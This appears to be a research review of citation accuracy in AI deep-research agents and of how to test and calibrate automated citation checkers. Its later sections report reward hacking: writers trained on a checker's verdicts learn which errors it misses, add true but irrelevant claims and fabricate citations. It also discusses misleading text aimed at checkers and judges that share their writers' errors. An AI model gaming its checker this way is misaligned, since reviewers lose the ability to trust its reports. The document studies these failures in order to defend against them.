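Some of the lowest figures for leading commercial models come from Onweller and colleagues. They ran a research agent on 14 models, using a pool of 130 questions that require information from several sources. A program split each report into sentences, matched the sentences with citations, checked whether each link worked and downloaded the cited pages. A judge model then decided whether each page was about the same topic as the sentence citing it, and whether it supported the facts, numbers and dates in that sentence.

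| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large (open) | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
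| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open) | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B (open) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the eleven commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. So a reader who clicks on a few citations and finds relevant pages learns very little about whether they support the claims. The three open models often failed to produce a report with valid citations, succeeding on only 17–40% of the questions.

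The sample is probably smaller than 130 questions per model. The paper reports that one model produced valid citations for 83.3% of questions and another for 96.7%. These figures match 25 and 29 out of 30, but no whole number out of 130 gives either one. Each report contains many claims, so the scores are still based on a fair number of verdicts, but the range of topics may be narrow.

### How the scoring rules affect the result

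Several of the rules could make the support scores too low. The most important is probably the rule that each citation is checked separately. A sentence that combines two sources is likely to fail both checks, even if the sources together support it. Suppose a report has 100 properly supported sentences, 80 citing one source and 20 combining two. Those 20 could produce 40 failures, and the report would score 80 out of 120, or 67%.

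Applying a closing citation to all the preceding uncited sentences can also lower the score, because some of those sentences may be the writer's own comments or come from somewhere else.

Counting a missing fact as a failure is right when the question is whether the citation supports the claim. But the judge also gives uncertain cases a zero, and the uncertainty may only mean that the page was confusing.

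For the relevance test, the program cut each page to 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues don't say whether they did the same for the support test. If they did, any fact past the cutoff would have counted as missing, while the page would still have looked relevant.

The judge's mistakes could move the score in either direction. Onweller and colleagues calibrated it by reviewing 50–100 of its verdicts, but they don't report how often they agreed with it. Judging support is difficult even for strong models. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), eight judge models scored between 0.65 and 0.75 out of 1 on F1, which penalises both wrong approvals and wrong rejections, though the examples were deliberately hard. Still, a judge would have to reject 40% of the supported claims to turn a true support rate of 80% into a score of 48%, so judge errors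 alone probably don't explain the low scores.

However, the count excludes sentences with no citation attached or following them, which can make the results look better because a writer can avoid failures by not citing anything. Overall, the true share of cited claims with adequate support is probably higher than 39–77%, but nobody has rescored the same reports under more lenient rules to find out how much higher.

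### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also tested whether more research improves the citations. They limited two models to between 2 and 150 tool calls (searches and similar actions) and measured how often the cited pages supported the claims.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
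| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.4's score fell by 62 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 22, while the scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. The researchers suspect information overload, meaning that the more passages a model collects, the more likely it is to mix up which fact came from which page.

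The direction of the result is more convincing than the exact figures. The paper doesn't report the number of claims for each setting, and a score of 78.6% could come from as few as 11 out of 14, or 80% from 4 out of 5. GPT-5.4's final 16.7% must be based on more than a hundred citations, since 99.2% of its links worked. But the figures don't match the main comparison well. In that comparison, GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, higher than it did here at any setting from 10 calls upward, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.2%, lower than it did at any of the seven settings here.

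The scoring rule may also explain part of the fall. An agent with more sources will probably write more sentences that combine them, and each such sentence can fail several times. This probably doesn't explain the whole fall for GPT-5.4. If 79% of its single-source sentences still passed, about two-thirds of all its sentences would have to combine two sources and fail both checks to bring the score down to 17%.

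Reviewers can't infer from a long search that a report cites its sources carefully. But limiting an agent to two searches won't necessarily improve the report, because an agent that reads only two pages will miss most of what is known.

### Why other studies report higher scores

The best-known higher figures come from *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a set of 100 research tasks in 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from it. A model extracts each cited statement and its web address from a report, merges statements that repeat the same fact from the same page, and judges whether the page supports each resulting statement. *Citation accuracy* is the share of supported statements in each report, averaged over all tasks.

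In April and May 2025, the four deep research agents scored as follows:

| Agent | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per report | Unsupported citations per report (approximate) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Perplexity | 90.2% | 31 | 3 |
| Grok | 83.6% | 8 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.4% | 111 | 25 |
| OpenAI | 78.0% | 41 | 12 |

The last column follows from the other two. Gemini's agent was slightly more accurate than OpenAI's but left about twice as many citations to fix, because its reports contained many more citations overall.

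Twelve ordinary models with web search varied much more, from 39.4% for Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro to 94.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 78–94% range sometimes given for this benchmark leaves out the low-scoring models.

Du and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts with human verdicts on 100 statements. The judge agreed with 96% of the human "support" verdicts and 92% of the "not support" verdicts. At those rates, a true support rate of 80% would be measured as about 78%, so the judge probably didn't distort the scores much.

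Much of the gap between the two studies may come from what they count. Hirsch and colleagues measured 87.6% citation precision and 64.5% citation recall on the same reports from AI-Q, an open research system from Nvidia. Most of the citations supported their sentences, but more than a third of the sentences that needed support didn't fully have it. Du and colleagues' accuracy score resembles precision, since it covers only statements with a citation and measures how often the cited page supports the statement.

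Error rates also vary by system. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran two open agents on tasks from DeepResearch Bench. The agents scored 0.47 and 0.41 out of 1 on that benchmark's citation measure. GPT-5, acting as the judge, found content not properly grounded in the sources in 25 of 100 reports from one agent and 80 of 100 from the other. The first agent more often failed by drifting from the question, which a source check would not detect.

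In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) audited shorter answers from chat models with web search. They put 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange forums to ten models and compared 761,495 citations with the cited pages. A judge rated each sentence's faithfulness to its source on a five-point scale, and 30.6% of citations received one of the two lowest ratings. The rate for individual models ranged from 12.3% to 44.9%. Because the scale has intermediate levels, a sentence with a small distortion can avoid the two lowest ratings but fail a strict yes-or-no test.

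Fidelity was worse in answers with up to five citations (a 33.7% failure rate) than in those with more than twenty (28.2%). Onweller and colleagues found the opposite pattern across models. Neither comparison holds the model constant, so the number of citations is a poor guide to their quality. Although only 13.1% of Claude Sonnet's citations failed, 62.9% of its answers contained at least one failure.

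The audit also rated whether the type of source suited the subject, for example whether a medical answer relied on a health agency or a personal blog. GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources only 8.0% of the time but misrepresented its sources in 42.3% of citations. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. A reviewer who checks only whether sources support the claims would prefer Claude Haiku and might not notice its unsuitable sources. On one question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and represented it faithfully. Models from Perplexity and Google cited marketing blogs, and 80–100% of their citations failed the fidelity test.

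In *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the AI search company Perplexity, the best system scored 64.6% for citation quality. This score measures whether reports cite suitable primary documents, not how often the cited sources support the claims. Experts wrote about 39 criteria for each of 100 tasks, of which about five concern citation quality. A judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the important ones carry more weight. A report could score well by citing the right documents even if it misstates them, or lose points even if its own sources support everything it claims.

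The *DRACO* scores also depend heavily on the judge. The best system scored 70.5% overall with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 50.4% with GPT-5.2 and 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although it came first each time. That system was Perplexity's own, but the company made the test harder for itself by revising any task on which its agent scored above 90%.

| Study | What the score measures | Systems | Score |
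|---|---|---|---:|
| Onweller and colleagues | Sentence–citation pairs that pass a strict support test | 11 commercial models | 39–77% |
| Du and colleagues | Cited statements that the page supports | 4 deep research agents | 78–90% |
| Yu and colleagues | Citation measure from DeepResearch Bench | 2 open agents | 41–47% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Sentences that their citations fully support | AI-Q | 65% |
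| Seo and colleagues | Citations that reflect the page at least moderately well | 10 chat models with search | 55–88% |
| *DRACO* | Weighted criteria about citing primary documents | Best of 7 systems | 65% |

A reviewer planning to check a report from a good commercial agent can reasonably assume that 10–25% of its citations won't support the statements attached to them, which is 30 to 75 citations out of 300. If every part of every sentence must have support, perhaps a third to a half of the sentences will fail.

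### Newer models

There are few support rates for models released since mid-2026. The closest figures come from the medical quotation test by Zhang and colleagues, where 85.1% of Claude Opus 5's claims had support somewhere in the text it had read. GPT-5.4 reached 92.7% on that measure, compared with 47.7% in the reports Onweller and colleagues tested. The models in the medical test didn't have to find their own sources, so the gap suggests that many of the errors in real reports come from finding, combining and citing sources rather than from misreading a single page. The two studies scored support differently, so I can't draw a firmer conclusion.

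Rankings of newer systems mostly measure qualities other than error rates. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) reproduces DeepResearch Bench's official report-quality ranking from September 2026, in which GPT-5.5 judged reports on comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well they followed instructions. A system can do well on such qualities with hardly any usable citations. In *DREAM* (2026), an open agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had the best factuality and writing scores of three systems, but scored 4.8 out of 100 for citation integrity because it rarely attached a source to a claim.

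### Where the errors enter

A deep research system usually has several agents. In the simplest version, a *searcher* condenses web pages, a *researcher* turns the results into notes with citations, and an *orchestrator* assembles the final report. A fact or its citation can get lost at each handover. Hirsch and colleagues trace these losses by testing each agent only against the material it received.

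For a given sentence, a judge model first looks for everything in the agent's input that supports it. If the support is incomplete, the sentence is a hallucination. Otherwise, the judge removes the uncited passages and checks whether the rest still suffices. Finally, it checks whether the sentence carries the citations it needs. A sentence can fail in four ways:

- *Hallucination*: the agent's input doesn't fully support the sentence.
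- *Uncited input reliance*: the input supports the sentence, but only with the help of passages that have no citation.
- *Uncited output*: cited passages support the sentence, but the agent left the citation out.
- *Insufficient citations*: the agent cited only some of the sources that the sentence needs.

The procedure traces an error in the final report back to its origin, starting with the orchestrator. If the orchestrator's sentence fails the test, the procedure attributes the error to the orchestrator. If the sentence passes, the procedure moves back to the agent that supplied the passage, and so on until it finds an error or reaches an original web page. It reads the pages from the system's own logs, so paywalls and later changes to the pages can't cause false failures.

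Hirsch and colleagues applied this to three open systems on 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench:

| System | Citation recall | Errors that arose in the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100.0% | 95% |

In AI-Q, about 41% of the sentences that needed citations lacked full support. Less than a third of those errors, or roughly 13% of all such sentences, were hallucinations. In the rest, the agent had the evidence but mishandled the citation. In a 300-claim report with the same error rates, about 124 claims would fail. About 38 of them would go beyond the agent's evidence, and the other 86 might need only a better citation.

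The same symptom took different forms in the other two systems. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes instead of web pages, a problem a developer could probably fix. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, often attached an invented statistic to a real source. TrajectoryKit's overall quality score was still close to MS-Agent's.

The 84.7% figure partly reflects how the procedure assigns errors to agents. If a researcher agent passes on an uncited note and the orchestrator uses it, the procedure faults the orchestrator for relying on it. When Hirsch and colleagues tested AI-Q's agents individually, the researcher made mistakes in 70.8% of its sentences and the orchestrator in 30.9%. The orchestrator is the last agent that could catch a problem, but the material it receives is often poor.

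Agents made the fewest mistakes when they worked from one document. MS-Agent's searcher, which summarised pages one at a time, made mistakes in 0.9% of sentences, compared with 62.0% for AI-Q's searcher, which summarised all the results of a search together. The two use different models, which may explain some of the difference, but the result fits the finding that an agent's claims are less often supported as it collects more sources.

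The procedure agreed with human annotators 76% of the time and chose the right supporting passages in 75% of relevant cases. The annotators also disagreed with each other at times (kappa of 0.71). The large differences between systems are probably real, but a difference of a few points could easily come from the judge's errors.

The study then tested two small changes to AI-Q on 50 tasks. One replaced the researcher's notes with extracts from the cited pages. The other added an instruction telling the orchestrator not to use information without a citation.

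| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| Instruction to use only cited information | 69.6% | 91.0% |

Neither change noticeably affected the overall quality of the reports. Recall rose by about 5 points, but each recall score has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the gains could be due to chance. The changes are still worth trying because they take almost no extra resources. With either change, about 30% of the sentences that needed support were still not fully supported.

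## Testing a checker against manipulation, and against writers trained to pass it

Suppose a checker correctly flags the claim that absences at Northfield School fell by a fifth, because the cited newsletter gives no figure. The claim could still get past it in four ways:

- *Harmless rewording.* The report says "a 20% drop" instead of "a fall of a fifth", and the verdict changes although the meaning hasn't.
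- *Misleading text.* Someone words the report or the source so as to mislead the checker.
- *A bad source.* The report cites a web page that gives the figure, but the page's author made it up.
- *Optimisation.* The writer keeps revising the claim until the checker approves it, or a developer has trained the writer on the checker's verdicts.

### Rewording and changed numbers

Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, tested how harmless rewording affects 11 open models that judge whether a table or figure from a scientific paper supports a claim. Each claim came with the original evidence and an altered version that refuted the claim. Another model rewrote the claims in five styles, for example with better grammar or in a more cautious tone. In two further versions, it only inserted one word, such as "approximately".

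Accuracy hardly changed for most models. The strictest score counts a claim as correct only if the checker is right about both versions of the evidence. With cautious wording, Gemma 4 31B's score fell from 61.0% to 55.7% and InternVL3-8B's from 20.8% to 13.5%, but few other drops were statistically significant.

Cautious wording had a more consistent effect on confidence, which Wu and colleagues measured as the share of ten runs in which a model answered "supported". For refuted claims, cautious wording raised this share in all 11 models, by 2 to 9 percentage points. The majority verdict rarely changed, because most models gave the same answer in nearly every run. Some of the rise may be justified, since "roughly 30%" is easier to support than "30%", but it persisted when the researchers excluded rewrites that hedged a number or comparison. A writer that hedges a lot may therefore get a few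 more borderline claims approved.

Changing a number is a harder test, because the checker has to notice a small edit that makes the claim false. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) edited the numbers in real claims, sometimes keeping the value ("350" became "three hundred fifty") and sometimes changing it. GPT-5.4 Pro accepted 80.3% of true claims after a harmless edit, up from 78.1% before. It rejected 74.0% of originally true claims that an edit had made false.

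That last figure is probably too low because it includes claims in which "#" symbols replaced the number. The test counts these claims as false, although they are unreadable. GPT-5.4 Pro rejected only 17% of them. Without them, its detection rate is about 87%.

Training can make a checker much better at catching falsified claims, even with some kinds of edit it hasn't seen, but not all. A small model, Qwen3-8B, rejected 8.7% of the falsified claims after training on unedited claims alone, and 97.7% after training on edited ones as well. A second test changed the number in the evidence and left the claim as it was. The untrained model was right 91.0% of the time on this test, but the model trained on edited claims was right only 78.4% of the time. It accepted "grossed more than $25 million", for example, when the evidence gave $24.9 million. Training on both kinds of edit raised accuracy to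 about 98% on both tests.

There is weaker evidence for some simpler remedies. *NumPert* (2025), an earlier test with edited numbers, found that warning the model about such edits in the prompt recovered part of the lost accuracy. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) proposes scoring several paraphrases of each claim and reports better robustness in a preliminary experiment. Operators can easily add this step, and claims whose verdicts change between paraphrases are good ones to show a reviewer.

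### Misleading text and planted sources

Text written to mislead a checker can substantially lower its accuracy. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, list protection against such text among the field's open challenges. One precaution is to treat the source purely as data, so that the checker takes instructions only from its operator and can only return a verdict and a quotation, which a program compares with the source.

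A made-up page needs a different defence, because it does support the claim. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) reports that a Llama model's accuracy on English claims fell from 80% with the original evidence to 22% when the researchers subtly altered it. When they instead removed important evidence at the same severity setting, accuracy fell to 56%. Part of the drop from altered evidence is correct behaviour for a source checker, since its verdict should change when the source does. But a reader who takes "supported" to mean "true" would be misled.

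If the checker downloads the cited page itself, the writer can't supply an altered extract. If it also searches for other sources, it may find some that contradict the page.

Searching can also introduce errors, though. When Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4o search results for 697 claims from news stories it had written, its correct verdicts rose from 49% to 69%, but its wrong ones rose from 5% to 13%. Without the results, it had left many of these claims undecided. Irrelevant search results caused 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, models were 14 to 22 percentage points more accurate with the dataset's own evidence than with evidence they retrieved. A leading commercial model did worse with retrieved evidence than with the claim alone. An independent search is therefore more useful for giving the reviewer a second opinion than for automatically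 overruling the first verdict.

A rating of the source's reliability can also help, provided the reviewer sees it separately from the support verdict. The audit by Seo, Jeong and colleagues showed that a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Ratings won't catch every false page. The Northfield newsletter would probably get a good rating for news about the school, yet its editor misread the sleep survey. There is little evidence on how much either ratings or treating sources as data improves source checking.

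### When the writer can try again

A checker that catches 85% of unsupported claims misses 15% of them on the first attempt. If the writer may try n wordings and the checker's errors are independent, the probability that at least one wording passes is

1 − 0.85ⁿ.

If each wording of an unsupported claim has an independent 15% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five wordings passes is 1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.56. In a report with 30 unsupported claims, four or five would pass on the first attempt and about 17 within five. This applies only to revisions that leave the claim unsupported. Reviewers want writers to respond to a flag by correcting the claim.

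The errors are unlikely to be independent, because a checker that detects a false claim in one wording will often detect it in another. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) measured this kind of dependence in mathematics, where a rule-based program marked groups of eight answers to the same question. The correlation between the program's errors within a group was 0.53, so the eight verdicts carried about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

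The table shows how a correlation of that size would affect a checker with an 85% detection rate, if the chance of missing a claim varies between claims according to a beta distribution with a mean of 15%.

| Wordings tried | Unsupported claims that pass, independent errors | With a correlation of 0.53 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 28% | 21% |
| 5 | 56% | 29% |
| 10 | 80% | 35% |
| 20 | 96% | 41% |

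Programs that mark mathematics are very different from source checkers, so the last column is only an illustration. Xin also points out that some of the correlation may come from differences in question difficulty. Both columns assume that the writer rewords blindly, so a writer that learns which wordings work could do better than either column suggests.

The operator can limit the number of attempts and show the reviewer every version that the checker flagged. The operator can also run a final check with a second checker whose verdicts the writer never sees. If the second checker also catches 85% of unsupported claims and its errors are independent of the first one's, the share of unsupported claims that pass after five attempts falls from 56% to about 8%.

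### Training a writer on the checker's verdict

Training gives the writer far more attempts. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a score for each answer and gradually produces more of whatever scores well. If a checker provides the score, the writer may learn to be more accurate, or may learn which errors the checker misses.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these two effects by having a stronger reference panel score the same answers. The researchers trained models on medical and scientific questions, with a checker deciding which criteria each answer met. When GPT-4o-mini was the checker, its scores rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the two scores stayed close, but the panel still rejected 15–21% of the newly approved criteria in medicine and 19–28% in science.

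Factuality scores create another problem, because a writer can improve them with true statements that nobody needs. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 8B using VeriScore, the method that extracts checkable claims, to verify its answers against web searches. Their full reward was

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB,

where T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number with support. B is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and of general quality and relevance. With both at zero, ten supported claims out of ten score 0.91, more than 45 out of fifty (0.88), so a writer can gain by leaving out the riskier claims.

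| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

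The model with the highest share of supported claims gave the least helpful answers. It had learned to add general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, then gave a long list of facts about immigration law. A source check would pass nearly all of that answer.

When the model was rewarded for accuracy alone, the number of supported claims rose, but the total number of claims fell from about 46 to 40 per answer. Chen and colleagues warn that such a reward can also lead a model to give much shorter and less detailed answers. A different method, in which the model learned from its own most accurate answers, raised the share of claims that were supported to 55.9% but reduced their number from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer.

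Adding relevance to the reward solved most of the problem while keeping most of the gain in accuracy. The size of that gain is somewhat uncertain because VeriScore scored the answers in both training and testing. The researchers used a different underlying model for each, but no person checked the results.

Other projects change the reward in similar ways. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a score for general quality and a penalty for excessive length. *Proof-of-Use* (2025), a training method for deep research agents, bases part of the reward on how the agent responds when its evidence changes, to discourage it from citing sources it didn't use.

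Ordinary training may already encourage fabricated citations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked twelve open models at different stages of training 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% in models that had only learned to predict text, and 56.7% after the further training that turns such models into assistants. The effect of asking for citations was also worse in the assistants, by 47.8 percentage points.

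Naboulsi then built an automatic evaluator that judged citations only by their surface features, without checking whether the sources existed. It preferred the assistants' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. This fits the idea that training rewards the appearance of evidence, but Naboulsi considers that idea unproven. The assistants may have been following the instruction to cite something, and the study didn't change the reward during training. Either way, any reward for citations should depend on a check that the source exists.

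### Errors that the writer and the checker share

A checker from the same model family as the writer may miss the same errors the writer missed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a model judging answers accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. As a result, judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider.

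To measure how similar two models' mistakes are, one has to allow for chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent (0.9² + 0.1²). A standard measure is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the observed agreement and c_exp is the agreement expected by chance. If the two models agree on 91% of questions, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

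*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extended this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the models' probabilities. Nine judge models then marked 39 models' answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for how accurate those models were. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

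In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Replacing a checker with a newer model could therefore make checks more accurate but less independent of the writer. Goel and colleagues caution that these are correlations. Their judges also answered from memory, whereas a source checker is given the document, which should expose some shared false beliefs. However, the deletion tests by Deng and colleagues show that models don't always rely on the document.

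Yao and colleagues compared self-checking with cross-checking directly. GPT-4o and GLM-4 judged claims from each other's news stories and their own, again from memory. Leaving out the claims that a model declined to judge, the wrong verdicts were:

| Claims written by | Judged by GPT-4o | Judged by GLM-4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 33 of 382 (8.6%) | 12 of 297 (4.0%) |
| GLM | 9 of 415 (2.2%) | 15 of 354 (4.2%) |

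Each model was wrong about twice as often as the other when checking stories it had written itself. But the advantage of cross-checking mostly disappears if correct verdicts with faulty reasoning also count as errors. The error rates on GPT-4o's stories are then 9.9% and 8.4%, and on GLM-4's stories GPT-4o does slightly worse than GLM-4, at 12.3% to 11.0%. The researchers had also put false details in the story prompts, so many of the errors in the stories weren't the writing model's own mistakes. The experiment therefore gives only weak support for using a different model as the checker. Kwon and colleagues provide better evidence from multi-step questions, where a separately trained checker improved accuracy and self-checking slightly lowered it.

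Using several checkers is a natural response, and the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* notes that any single learned checker needs either protection or other checkers alongside it. Checkers don't all make the same mistakes. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) found that five leading methods for measuring factuality were inconsistent with one another across 11 datasets.

But adding checkers helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judge models. The number of independent judges that would provide the same information is roughly

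10/(1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

Choosing a different kind of model doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised judging models from two other vendors. The two kinds of judge made correlated errors, and using them in sequence brought only small gains.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share, and choosing the voting method before applying it to new data. For source checking, the operator could use such a set to pick a second checker that catches what the first one misses, even if the second is slightly less accurate overall. When the two disagree about a claim, a reviewer should see both verdicts and the passages each checker relied on.

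## Measuring a checker before relying on it

Published error rates describe other checkers working on other reports. An operator's checker may do better or worse, because the reports it checks may contain different mistakes and its prompt may set a different standard of support. To measure its error rate, people have to label a sample of claims from the operator's reports and compare their labels with the checker's verdicts.

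### Labelling a sample

1. *Fix the claims and the standard.* Split the reports into claims first, and write down what counts as supported.
2. *Draw claims at random.* Include claims that the checker passed as well as those it flagged, from several recent reports by the same writer.
3. *Have two people label every claim independently.* They need the cited source but shouldn't see the checker's verdict.
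4. *Settle their disagreements.* They can discuss each case or ask a third person, but should record how often they disagreed.
5. *Calculate the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, with intervals.*
6. *Use a fresh sample after any change.* A prompt that someone has adjusted to fit the old sample will look better on it than it is.

Comparing a model judge with experts can mislead if they check different claims. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked experts to check the citations in AI-written research reports and let them choose which claims to check, but the model judge had chosen different ones. When the researchers repeated the comparison on the same claims, agreement rose to 69% for citation recall and 75% for citation precision, and the model was usually more lenient than the experts.

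Suppose two reviewers label 200 claims from several reports on school start times, and find that 40 are unsupported. The checker's verdicts on the same claims are:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsupported | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Supported | 16 | 144 | 160 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The detection rate is 34/40, or 85% (95% interval 71% to 93%), and the false-alarm rate is 16/160, or 10% (95% interval 6% to 16%). The detection rate is less certain because it is based on only 40 claims.

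Annotators in *Verifying the Verifiers* needed four minutes per claim. At that rate, two people who each label all 200 claims would spend about 27 hours in total. They could halve that by labelling all 50 flagged claims and a random 50 of the 150 passed ones. They would then expect to find 34 unsupported claims among the flagged ones and two among the passed ones. Each passed claim in the sample represents three, so the two count as six, and the estimated detection rate is 34 out of 40, or 85%. Without this correction, it would be 34 out of 36, or 94%. The smaller sample makes the estimate depend heavily on those two claims. If the sample contained four unsupported passed claims instead, the estimate would be 74%.

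Any deliberately balanced sample needs the same weighting. The validation sample in *EverydayBench* (2026), for example, had 90 pairs of claims and web pages, balanced across three verdicts. Balancing is an efficient way to compare a judge with people, but the mix of verdicts won't match that of real reports.

### The same checker on a better report

Now suppose the writer improves and only 3% of its claims are unsupported, or 6 in 200. With the same error rates, the checker flags about five of those six and about 19 (10%) of the 194 supported claims, so only about one flag in five is right.

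In general, if d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and π the share of claims that are unsupported, the share of flags that are right is

dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)).

| Claims unsupported | Flags per 200 claims | Flags that are right | Passed claims that are unsupported |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 50 | 68% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 35 | 49% | 1.8% |
| 3% | 24 | 21% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 22 | 8% | 0.2% |

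The checker is no worse on the better reports, and the claims it passes are more reliable than before. But a reviewer who finds four out of five flags incorrect may stop taking them seriously. To keep 68% of flags correct when 3% of claims are unsupported, the checker would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.2%.

Overall accuracy doesn't show how well a checker catches unsupported claims. When 3% of claims are unsupported, the checker's verdicts are right 90% of the time, while a program that passed every claim would be right 97% of the time without catching any unsupported ones.

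### Estimating the error rate from the flags

An operator who has measured the checker can use it to estimate the error rate in reports that nobody has labelled. The share of flagged claims isn't a good estimate by itself. In the example it is 25%, although only 20% of the claims are unsupported. It includes the unsupported claims that the checker detects and the supported ones that it wrongly flags:

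p = dπ + f(1 − π) = f + (d − f)π,

where p is the share of claims flagged. Solving for π gives

π = (p − f)/(d − f) = (0.25 − 0.10)/(0.85 − 0.10) = 0.20.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists commonly use it to estimate how widespread a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the correction works only if the checker does better than guessing, meaning that d is greater than f.

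Since d and f are themselves estimates, their uncertainty carries over to the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for this. Written for unsupported claims, the standard error of π is approximately

√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/m_s + π² d(1 − d)/m_u] / (d − f),

where n is the number of new claims the checker has judged, and m_s and m_u are the numbers of supported and unsupported claims that people labelled.

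Suppose the checker flags 25% of 3,000 new claims. If its error rates are estimated from the labelled sample of 160 supported and 40 unsupported claims, the corrected estimate of the share of new claims that are unsupported has a standard error of 3.1 percentage points and a 95% interval of roughly 14% to 26%. Running the checker on more claims would hardly narrow the interval, because almost 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the two error rates.

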